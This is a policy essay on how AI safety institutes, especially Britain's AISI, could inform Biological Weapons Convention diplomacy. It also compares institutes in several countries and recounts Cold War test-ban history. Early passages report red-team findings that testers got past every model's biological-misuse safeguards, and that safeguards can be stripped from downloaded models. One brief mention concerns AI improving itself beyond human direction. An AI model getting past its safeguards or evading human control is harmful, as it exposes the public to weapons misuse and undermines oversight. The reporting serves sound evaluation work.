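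AISI's tests of safeguards may be more useful than its exam scores to delegates discussing how members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) should prevent such weapons at home. Its experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. With a trick that was already public, they took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against requests about biological misuse. A second model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours. AISI doesn't identify the models, so they may or may not come from the same company, but companies can evidently make misuse harder when they try. However, anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and AISI estimated that such models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A national rule that made companies improve their safeguards might therefore delay misuse by months rather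 than prevent it.

A British delegate could also quote the report's results in Geneva without seeming to accuse China or the United States, because AISI pools results and mostly leaves out the names of models and developers. The US center's assessments of Chinese models lack this advantage. However, a sceptical delegate can't check AISI's claims against a particular model, and AISI keeps the riskiest test questions secret.

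Its newest study in this area concerns specialised AI tools that design proteins or other molecules. Some developers withhold the code for these tools to control who uses them. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents, AI models that write and run software on their own, could rebuild such a tool from a limited description. They gave each agent training data and a fixed amount of time and computing power, but no internet access. The tools were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein's chemical sequence for a desired shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates new molecular structures; and a molecular design tool whose code isn't public.

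The agents did well with some of the tools and poorly with one highly complex tool. They had probably seen the open tools during training, and the researchers found moderate evidence that the agents were remembering as well as reasoning. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers should be careful about how much they publish, because someone could use a description to get around restrictions on access. This matters for arms control because several proposals for limiting the misuse of AI in biology rely on restricting dangerous tools to trusted users. A delegation supporting such a proposal in 2027 would want to know whether someone could rebuild the tool from a published paper.

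The AI Security Institute's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with "leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments", according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). "UK officials" could include the arms-control staff of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, or could mean only people in the Cabinet Office and the Home Office.

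### The Foreign Office's part in LASR

The Foreign Office has one published connection with AI security research, a partnership that on paper also included AISI's department, DSIT. The government launched it in November 2024. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists both departments as members, together with the intelligence agencies, two universities, the Turing Institute itself and Plexal, an innovation company.

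The Foreign Office's involvement in LASR probably has little to do with weapons treaties. LASR's stated aims are to make Britain more resilient to cyberattacks and help the economy grow, and the Turing Institute's description of it doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons. The Foreign Office has other reasons to join a cyber laboratory, since it negotiates with other governments about hacking and the Foreign Secretary is responsible for GCHQ. The official who deals with LASR may never have met the one who prepares for the BWC, because cyber policy and arms control are separate specialisms in most foreign ministries.

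The Foreign Secretary is responsible for both GCHQ, AISI's closest intelligence partner, and the diplomats who speak at treaty meetings. A determined Foreign Secretary could use that position to get AISI's results into the diplomats' brief. Without an instruction to pass it on, a report from AISI could stay at GCHQ, because GCHQ has no particular reason to think about a meeting on pathogens in Geneva.

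### Cabinet committees and the G20

Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. The Cabinet Office's May 2026 *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* shows how separate technology and foreign policy were while AISI was still in the science department. The science secretary sat on the committee for digital matters and technology with the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Prime Minister's chief secretary. The Foreign and Defence Secretaries sat on the National Security Council, where the science secretary had no regular seat. No committee with fixed members included both the Foreign Secretary and the science secretary. They could invite each other to committees when the agenda required it, and they met in full Cabinet, but neither arrangement is meant for routine questions about AI and weapons.

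Burnham announced a new committee on AI, which he will chair, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee (the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister) on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, names no other members, and the September update of the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* predates the announcement. If the Foreign Secretary joins, the committee could at least ask AISI to support British negotiators. But ministers at that level wouldn't discuss the brief for an ordinary BWC session, so an official would still have to arrange the details.

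The same announcement shows how AISI uses its access to Burnham. He had asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks. AISI told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without people directing it, which is a serious problem but a different one from whether a chatbot helps someone grow anthrax.

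AISI also has a growing diplomatic job. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. One of the compact's four principles includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could easily cover weapons, but the announcement doesn't mention the BWC or the CWC. The Miami summit and the BWC's annual meeting are both due in mid-December, and AISI's few specialists in international policy are likely to give their time to the summit because it matters more to the Prime Minister.

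### Security ties without visible treaty ties

AISI has become part of Britain's security system, but there is very little public evidence that arms-control diplomats have benefited. The job advertisement for AISI's director includes representing Britain on AI to "like-minded governments, international organisations and multilateral initiatives", but does not mention arms control. There seems to be no public record of AISI staff working in the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, the joint unit where diplomats and defence officials work on treaty policy.

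Dstl is still the most likely route. Its scientists advise British delegations and could use what they learn from AISI in a background paper without the public hearing about it. Officials have good reasons not to publicise such work, so the lack of published evidence isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen.

Still, most of AISI's publicly known security ties are with GCHQ, the NCSC and LASR, which all specialise in cyber security. Dstl is the partner with deep knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, but little is on record about its work with AISI beyond ministers' promises from early 2025. An MP could find out more by asking Narayan in a written question whether AISI contributed to Britain's brief for the BWC meetings in December 2026. Narayan could answer without revealing any of the findings.

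## Does the host ministry explain what institutes do? A comparison of countries

Britain and the United States both started their institutes in civilian departments, so comparing the two can't show how an institute under a security ministry would differ. Eight other countries and the EU have since set up similar institutes, and France put a national security office in joint charge of its own. If the host ministry matters as much as both sides of the argument think, the French institute should work more on weapons, publish less, and have closer contact with disarmament diplomats than the Japanese or Canadian one.

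### The other institutes

In 2024, the think tank CFG compared the first few institutes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. It found that some governments, such as Britain and the United States, had created a new body, while others, such as the EU and Singapore, had given the job to an existing one. Canada, South Korea, India, China and Australia launched or announced their institutes between November 2024 and November 2025. The table shows how each government originally organised its institute, except for France, where it shows the arrangement in January 2025. Some details may have changed since.

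| Institute | Host | Form | Power over developers | Security partners | Weapons risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Economy ministry, through its IT agency | Unit in the agency, with a council of ministries | None | National security staff, defence ministry and police, through the council | Among its stated concerns |
| South Korea | Science ministry, through a state research institute | Unit in the research institute | None; the ministry enforces the AI law | None prominent | Covers misuse in general |
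| Singapore | Digital ministry, through its media and telecoms regulator | University research centre | None | None prominent | Not prominent |
| Canada | Innovation and industry department | Small office that funds outside research | None | None prominent, though cybersecurity is a research priority | Covers advanced AI in general |
| France | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Network of four existing bodies | None | The secretariat itself and its cybersecurity agency | National security risks, without naming weapons |
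| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Office within the department | Can demand information, test models and fine companies | None comparable | Yes, under the code of practice for developers |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | Network of universities and research bodies | None | None prominent | Not prominent |
| Australia | Industry and science department | Unit in the department | None | Unclear | Unclear |
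| China | No single ministry | Association of universities, laboratories and state think tanks | None | Unclear | Some members study them |

None of these governments gave the job to a defence ministry, a foreign ministry or an intelligence agency alone, probably because officials in charge of digital policy were already working on AI when the summits of 2023 and 2024 created a demand for institutes. CFG thinks the European Commission gave its AI Office the duties of a safety institute only when governments announced a network of such bodies. The later founders could also copy Britain and the United States. So the table doesn't record nine independent judgments about where weapons testing belongs.

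China's counterpart is the hardest to classify. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, helped present it in Paris in February 2025, and much of its purpose is to talk to foreigners about AI safety. It may be closer to diplomacy than most of the others, but to general diplomacy on AI rather than arms control. Because Fu is retired, she doesn't write briefs for the Biological Weapons Convention.

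### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only institute in the table that can compel companies to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. These powers took effect in August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, under which they must assess whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Office has a clearer weapons mandate than the French institute, even though it is part of the Commission's digital department, which has no particular connection with weapons.

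CFG doubted in 2024 that the Office could be both a regulator and a safety institute, because a regulator has to enforce the law against companies whose trust a safety institute needs. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still hadn't hired a head for its AI safety unit or a chief scientist, while the British and American institutes had both recruited well-known researchers within three months. CFG suggested leaving the safety research to a new institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The delays are no longer recent, but the conflict between enforcing the law and keeping companies' trust remains.

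The EU's 27 member states belong to the BWC and send their own delegations, but the EU itself is not a member. Its diplomatic service, which is separate from the Commission, delivers statements on behalf of all 27. An AI Office finding would therefore have to pass from the Commission's digital department to the diplomatic service, and then be accepted by 27 governments, before it appeared in an EU statement. The AI Act also requires the Office to protect companies' confidential information, so even if it had better evidence on AI and weapons than any single European government, it might be able to give a delegation only a general summary.

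### France: a security office in joint charge

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the Prime Minister, leads it alongside the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to Indiplomacy. The SGDSN coordinates ministries on security and prepares the defence councils that the president chairs, so it is more like the national security staff in Britain's Cabinet Office than a defence ministry.

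INESIA has no separate legal existence. The government created it without setting up a new legal structure, as Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, explains. Four existing bodies do the work:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, is part of the SGDSN.
- Inria is the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national measurement laboratory, is the nearest French equivalent of NIST.
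- PEReN is a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

Only ANSSI belongs to the security side of government. In 2024 CFG listed France's institute as an AI evaluation centre run by Inria and LNE. The SGDSN has since taken joint charge of a group in which these two civilian laboratories still do much of the evaluation. LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems, according to LNE (2025). But its AI team is small, with fifteen engineers and PhDs, joined at times by students and trainees, according to a conference biography of the team's head, SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025).

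At its launch, INESIA had three subjects: national security risks from AI, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models. The first could include weapons, but the choice of members suggests that the government was thinking mainly of hacking. Neither the French armed forces' chemical and biological defence laboratory at Vert-le-Petit nor the atomic energy commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, is a member. The US center, which is part of the Commerce Department, has ten national laboratories on its task force, so it has closer formal ties to weapons scientists than INESIA, which a French security office helps to run.

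INESIA's members also have programmes of their own. In autumn 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating whether AI systems are secure and reliable, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). Better methods would help anyone who tests for weapons risks, including testers in other countries, but as a research programme it is unlikely to produce papers on a treaty timetable.

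An organisation chart in the SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* shows a sub-directorate for non-proliferation, science and technology. It appears to belong to the directorate for international, strategic and technological affairs, which had 63 staff, compared with 696 at ANSSI. The officials who follow weapons proliferation and the cyber specialists who contribute to INESIA therefore report to the same secretary general, who could instruct the non-proliferation office to read INESIA's findings before every BWC meeting. No public document seems to connect that office to INESIA. The Commerce Department has the same problem with its AI testers and its chemical treaty staff, though the SGDSN is much smaller and its main job is coordination.

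French treaty diplomats work in the foreign ministry's directorate for strategic affairs, security and disarmament. The ministry neither leads INESIA nor belongs to it, but there has been a personal link. Nicolas Roche, who headed the SGDSN when he appeared before a parliamentary committee in May 2025, had earlier run that directorate. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 3* (2025) records the hearing, which was about a cybersecurity bill. Roche would have known whom to tell in the foreign ministry about a worrying chemistry result. Such a link lasts only as long as the appointment, as with the GCHQ official who ran Britain's institute for a while.

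The SGDSN's position does help get AI considered at the highest level of government. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, reported that President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. Loupia also reported that the National Assembly still hadn't debated a cybersecurity law in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline. This seems to be the bill that Roche had testified about 17 months earlier. The president's attention hadn't got the bill through parliament, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will add a paragraph on AI to a brief for Geneva.

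### Japan: an economic agency with diplomats on its council

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry supervises. The agency runs professional exams for programmers and advises companies on cybersecurity, work that seems far removed from arms control.

However, the government also set up a council of ministries around the institute. The foreign ministry has been a member from the start, along with the defence ministry, the police, the national security secretariat and the ministries for science and communications. Supporters of a formal channel want this kind of joint body, and Japan's existed before the American task force. On paper, Japanese diplomats have a more regular connection with their country's AI testers than French diplomats do.

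It is much less clear whether disarmament officials use the connection. The foreign ministry had a different reason to join. Japan had led the G7's "Hiroshima process" on AI rules in 2023, and its technology diplomats would have wanted a technical body to support them. Those diplomats may be the only ones who attend. The institute's early publications were guides to help companies evaluate AI systems and attack them in tests. The guides cover harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security, and treat help with terrorism as one kind of harmful output among several. This approach is sensible for a bank or a hospital but gives a BWC delegation little to use.

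This is a bit surprising given Japan's history. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had also tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. The cult made serious mistakes despite having money and trained scientists, so it's a natural case for studying which mistakes an AI model could have corrected. CFG includes Japan among the institutes that had expressed concern about chemical and biological risks and committed to evaluating advanced models. But most of what the institute publishes is for businesses, as one would expect from the economy ministry's IT agency.

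Canada's institute also sits in an economic ministry and has much the same outlook. It received 50 million Canadian dollars over five years in the 2024 federal budget, about 10 million a year. Much of its research takes place elsewhere. There is no sign that it contributes to Canada's treaty work, although it has written about how to publish tests in sensitive subjects.

### The international network

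On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the US Commerce and State departments as joint hosts. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), the members call themselves "technical organisations". They chose to begin with AI-generated fakes, model testing and risk assessment methods. Their first joint test examined a Meta model's academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its abilities in several languages. A later exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, and neither exercise was about weapons.

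Having the State Department as host might have brought arms control into the network, but the network moved further from diplomacy. Members meeting in San Diego in December 2025 renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US center hosted the meeting, which it described as a search for best practices in automated tests. In February, CAISI (2026) added that it would keep advocating in the network "for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement. A negotiator from another member country might reasonably ask how compatible those two aims are.

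The network finished its first joint guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on running existing tests in which a computer, often another AI model, grades the answers. Its authors left out most of what a weapons delegation would want to know about:

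- studies of human uplift, for which they refer readers to a RAND paper
- attempts to get past a model's safeguards
- experts' judgments of whether a model can do specialised work
- tests of AI agents
- how to interpret the results

This was a reasonable place for evaluators to begin, because automated tests are cheap and new organisations usually start with them. But as a result, governments that agree on how to test a model on biology have not yet agreed on what they can infer from a high score about biological weapons.

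Parts of the guide would still be useful in a treaty discussion. Suppose two governments test the same model on the same questions about handling viruses, and one reports that it answers 20% of them while the other reports 60%. One of them may have graded more strictly. The guide recommends identical scoring rules and graders whenever testers compare models. The 20% could also reflect a badly written prompt or the model's refusal to answer. The guide calls the remedy "capability elicitation", which means trying to get a model's best performance. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may rewrite the prompts repeatedly to reduce refusals, but should document each change. A diplomat who knows this can ask both governments how hard they tried to get the model's best performance before deciding that one of them is exaggerating.

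The guide also warns that a test stops being informative once all the best models score highly on it. It suggests keeping test questions private for the same reason Scale AI withheld the DualChem questions.

The EU's code of practice already goes further than the network's advice by requiring companies' evaluations to show external validity, meaning that results under test conditions also hold in the real world. For weapons this is the hardest thing to show, because a real-world test would be unethical.

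Membership limits the network's diplomatic value too. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network still had its ten original members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, India and Russia are not members. All nine member countries belong to the BWC, and most are American allies. They could usefully agree on a method and present comparable results in Geneva, but Russia could dismiss a method it had no part in designing.

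After Seoul, the network's members planned to concentrate on AI agents. An agent that can plan experiments and operate software is more useful to a weapons maker than a model that only answers questions. But the network hasn't announced any work for treaty delegations.

France has since started a broader effort. On 9 November 2026, after talks in Paris, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. The French presidency's list of the work that the call follows includes the G7's Hiroshima process, companies' safety commitments from Seoul and a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September, but no weapons treaty. French presidential diplomacy on AI testing therefore produced another agreement about AI, much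 like the one Britain is seeking through the G20.

### Mandate, secrecy and contact with diplomats

The host ministry is a poor guide to whether an institute studies weapons. The British, American and EU bodies give the most prominence to weapons risks, and all three began in science, commerce or digital departments. The French institute's host has the strongest security role, but the institute has no visible weapons programme.

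A host may have more influence on whom an institute writes for. Singapore's institute works under a regulator that helps businesses adopt AI, and its contribution to the network's recent papers explains how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it, which is useful to a company buying a chatbot. Japan's guides are also practical for businesses. INESIA's paper covers what evaluators should do first when money and expertise are short, and has no obvious security focus. It recommends first establishing which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change what happens next, then using quick tests to see whether a longer study is worthwhile. An institute that followed this advice for a foreign ministry would begin by asking what the delegation might do differently if the uplift turned out to be large, which is a better starting point than most of the arrangements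 in Washington or London provide.

Secrecy seems to depend more on the subject of a test than on the ministry. Canada's institute, which belongs to an economic department, argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and detailed knowledge of how to get past safeguards. Britain's institute kept its biology and chemistry questions private while it was in the science department. INESIA publishes papers with the other institutes, but it might also do classified work on weapons, and because the SGDSN leads it, it would be better placed than most to keep that work secret. The comparison shows that civilian institutes keep secrets when the subject calls for it, but it is weakest on this point because outsiders can't tell how much a security-led institute is hiding.

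Contact with diplomats is the reverse of what the prediction implies. The foreign ministry has a seat on the council in Japan, where the institute's host is an economic ministry, but not in France, where the host is a security body. Neither country's disarmament officials have any published right to receive test results.

This comparison rests on very few cases. France is the only country in the table with a security office in charge, and that office shares the job with the economy ministry. France also differs from the others in ways unrelated to the host. Its institute has no staff or legal existence of its own, and France has less need to do weapons assessments itself because the EU already has a regulator that can demand them from companies. This one case can refute the claim that a security host automatically leads to weapons work or contact with diplomats, but it can't show what would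 happen if a government put a well-funded institute in its defence ministry.

Money and access to models explain what institutes do at least as well as the host ministry does. Britain started with more than £100 million. The EU's office began with €46.5 million, and Singapore's centre began in 2022 with about $37 million for work much broader than AI safety. Studies of uplift need many participants, specialists to grade their work and sometimes a laboratory, and an office with Canada's budget could afford few such studies.

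The United States is a difficult case for this explanation because its institute has so little money. But the institute can borrow scientists from the national laboratories, and most of the leading AI companies are American and want good relations with their own government. Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but an institute in Ottawa or Seoul has to persuade foreign companies to share models before release, and those companies have limited patience for repeated testing. Some developers told CFG that they worked with Britain's institute because it did the best work. If that's right, a government that wants its own evidence on AI and weapons should worry first about whether its testers are good enough for companies to want to work with them, and then about which minister they report to.

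## Does technical advice have to come from inside the delegation? Arms-control precedents

The oldest AI institutes have existed for only three years, so older treaties are a better guide to what happens to technical advice during a long negotiation. Since 1958 governments have asked scientists how to detect secret nuclear tests and biological weapons programmes, and most of those scientists worked for universities, research institutes, weapons laboratories or defence ministries. Their advice usually reached the negotiators anyway. It was harder to keep the advice up to date and to find governments willing to act on it.

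| Case | Who employed the scientists | Who asked them | How their advice reached negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts on nuclear tests, 1958 | Universities, a telephone company, weapons laboratories and government agencies | President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev | The scientists negotiated a joint report themselves |
| US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961 to 1999 | The agency | The agency's leaders and US delegations | Agency staff helped write US positions and instructions |
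| Group of Scientific Experts on seismology, from 1976 | National research institutes and defence laboratories | The disarmament conference in Geneva | Reports to the conference, and members who also advised delegations |
| VEREX, on biological weapons, 1992 to 1993 | A mixture of ministries and laboratories | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | A report to all members |
| Britain's laboratories at Porton Down and Aldermaston | The defence ministry and, at first, the atomic energy authority | The Foreign Office and the defence ministry | Background papers, practical trials and seats on delegations |

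### Geneva, 1958

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if Britain and the United States did the same. Eisenhower replied that experts should first work out whether anyone could detect cheating. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but accepted Eisenhower's proposal in May.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that month records a discussion of who should lead the Western team. The State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the White House science adviser and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the nuclear weapons, took part. One State Department official thought a known supporter of a ban would be safest, because Moscow couldn't then blame failure on the chairman's views. Another wanted to avoid a "weaponeer". The job went to James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories with a reputation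 for neutrality.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with most of the American scientists involved, describes how officials balanced the rest of the team. Robert Bacher, a university physicist, mildly favoured a ban, while Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's radiation laboratory, opposed one. The Atomic Energy Commission's chairman had first proposed Edward Teller, the ban's best-known opponent, but gave up when others resisted. Weapons scientists from Livermore, the laboratory Teller had helped found, still went to Geneva as advisers and stayed in touch with him by cable and telephone. The State Department sent three fairly junior officers, while the Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

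Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters in June that the experts had a purely technical job and wouldn't need political guidance. A few weeks earlier, he had said privately that they would need a good deal of it. He had also wanted them to propose several detection systems for politicians to choose from, and thought that a 50 to 75% chance of catching a test might be enough to deter Moscow. But nobody in Washington decided how small an explosion the system had to detect. That depended on how much a country could gain from small secret tests, which was a military and political judgement. When the National Security Council (NSC) discussed a scientific panel's report on a test ban that April, it spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection.

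The experts quickly agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive dust would reveal most tests in the air or at sea. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because seismic waves might be the only sign of them. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant seismograph should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first movement at some stations should be downwards. To tell the two apart, seismologists needed a clear reading from several stations. A small explosion gives a weak signal that background noise can hide, so detecting smaller tests requires more stations.

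The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). From this the American team calculated that a worldwide system able to identify one-kiloton tests would need about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, found a compromise by raising the threshold to five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. The system would still leave 20 to 100 events of that size unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

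In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville, an American adviser at the conference, describes being impressed by how far the Soviets had moved. They accepted 15 to 20 foreign-monitored posts on their territory, with 30 or more staff each, and agreed to inspections in principle. Many Americans had arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a monitoring system they could evade. Scoville left thinking that they did not intend to test in secret, partly because they had pushed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted.

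Advisers today can't expect to influence policy as quickly as the Geneva experts did in 1958. Their conference ended on 21 August. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their conclusions and proposed negotiations. These opened ten weeks later, with the experts' report as their technical basis. The Western scientists had referred only one piece of wording to Washington, about flights to collect air samples.

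Jacobson and Stein think this was a poor way to make a decision. A few scientists with little guidance had chosen the size of explosion the United States would try to detect. By recommending a single network, they had also left the diplomats little to bargain with. A negotiator can normally offer fewer inspections in return for more stations, but the Soviets treated the report as fixed. But the US government was so divided that it might never have started negotiating without the report.

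### New data and a split along national lines

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II test series. By the end of December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials had learned that the seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the experts had expected from Rainier, and that the first movement was harder to read. What the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions applied more closely to explosions of about 20 kilotons.

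The officials decided to show the Soviets the data before publishing it. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected them to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept it. Instead, the Soviets refused to consider it for months, then sent their seismologists to a second technical meeting in November 1959.

Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the scientists there split by nationality over the same measurements. One dispute was about how an explosion's size relates to its seismic magnitude. If *M* is the magnitude and *Y* the size in kilotons, and the logarithms are to base 10, the two sides' formulas were:

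- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 20-kiloton explosion the formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. That gap matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. The 1958 report had given a figure of 10,000.

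Both sides had respectable reasons for their figures. The Soviets left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves. The Americans thought it improper to discard valid readings. Barth found no sign that either team disbelieved its own case. The data was uncertain enough that scientists could honestly choose the interpretation that suited their government.

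Politics didn't explain everything. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, following a suggestion from Teller, had calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might give a signal up to 300 times weaker. Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, presented the theory to the Soviets together with Hans Bethe, who strongly supported one. Bethe accepted the physics even though it hurt the case for a ban.

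The pessimistic American figures were also wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The type of rock also mattered more than anyone had realised. In 1961 a three-kiloton American explosion in salt gave stronger signals than an earlier five-kiloton one in Nevada's volcanic rock. The salt explosion was about 350 metres deep, but seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometres and would have taken it for an earthquake.

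The experts were too hopeful in August 1958 and too pessimistic a few months later, both times generalising from a handful of explosions. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledged this limitation. The panel also called for a large research programme, which may have been the most useful result. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The panel proposed about $18 million, and the government provided it. Richards and Zavales note that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted to in 1963.

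By then the politicians had stopped waiting. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, allowed them underground, and set up no monitoring network. The American delegation that went to Moscow to negotiate it included a seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet colleagues. The Soviets replied that all their seismologists were out of town or otherwise unavailable.

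### An agency with its own scientists

President Kennedy created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, partly because the government had been badly prepared for the test-ban talks. *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008), Senate testimony by ACDA's former general counsel, explains that Kennedy kept the agency out of the State Department because diplomats are supposed to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often means annoying them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported the separation, testifying that disarmament raised technical and military problems his department wasn't designed to handle. ACDA's director could go directly to the president.

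Franklin Long, a chemist, ran ACDA's bureau of science and technology and sometimes chaired the interagency committee that rewrote the American position on a test ban in 1962. In March of that year, the U.S. State Department sent the delegation in Geneva its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, on what British and American experts had concluded about detection. One ACDA official drafted it and Long cleared it, an unusually short path for technical advice. DualChem's results would have to pass through many more hands to reach The Hague.

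But ACDA didn't do most of the research it relied on. The Pentagon ran the big seismology programme, Vela, before and after Kennedy created the agency. ACDA's scientists mainly turned other people's results into negotiating positions, and had the rank to get those positions heard.

Graham credits ACDA with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The State Department preferred to build a shared nuclear force with European allies, and ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone. Graham spent much of his career at ACDA and may be generous to it, but the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*, written as the agency closed in 1999, gives a similar account. The association also concedes that ACDA's effectiveness was always limited by its leaders and by the president's interest in arms control. President Nixon cut the agency's budget by 30% in 1973. Under President Reagan, its directors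 were often opponents of arms control.

By the 1990s the agency had many critics. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* found that other departments had built up their own expertise, leaving ACDA with an edge in only a few areas, such as chemical disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* cited a 1992 inspection in which hundreds of experts couldn't agree on the agency's purpose. But the foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* had recommended giving ACDA more work, to reduce diplomats' influence on technical questions. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva from 1990 to 1997, remembered the agency after the 1994 elections as "under attack and crippled", according to ADST's *ACDA USIA Merger into State* (2016), a collection of diplomats'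 recollections.

A bargain over another treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), ended ACDA as a separate agency. Holum recalls in *Looking Back* that Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called the agency and its mission "Cold War relics". Helms could hold up the Senate's vote on the CWC, and the White House wanted to ratify in time to influence how inspections would work, so it agreed to merge ACDA into the State Department. The merger took effect on 1 April 1999.

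ACDA's staff negotiated hard over the terms of the merger. The new Under Secretary for arms control would attend every NSC meeting on the subject and could write to the president through the Secretary of State, who could add comments but had to forward the memo. Just before the merger, John Holum, ACDA's last director, argued that it might be a product of the agency's success, because arms control had become more central to foreign policy (USIS Washington File, *Transcript*, 1999).

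Fourteen years later Holum, the former director, thought the merger had failed. Holum's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* describes how the direct line to the president faded and the technical experts retired, left in frustration or weren't replaced. Senior posts increasingly went to career diplomats, on the theory that a good generalist can master any subject. Holum suspects that a scientist can learn to negotiate more easily than a diplomat on a three-year posting can learn the science. The George W. Bush administration also dismissed the department's whole board of outside scientists who advised on arms control and didn't re-establish it until 2005, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*.

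It's hard to know how much of this to blame on the merger, because the Bush administration disliked formal arms control and would probably have neglected a separate agency too. Graham argues that a later president can revive a neglected agency, whereas a neglected office inside a large department tends to disappear. In 2005 the State Department announced that it would combine its arms-control and non-proliferation bureaus, as it did again in 2025.

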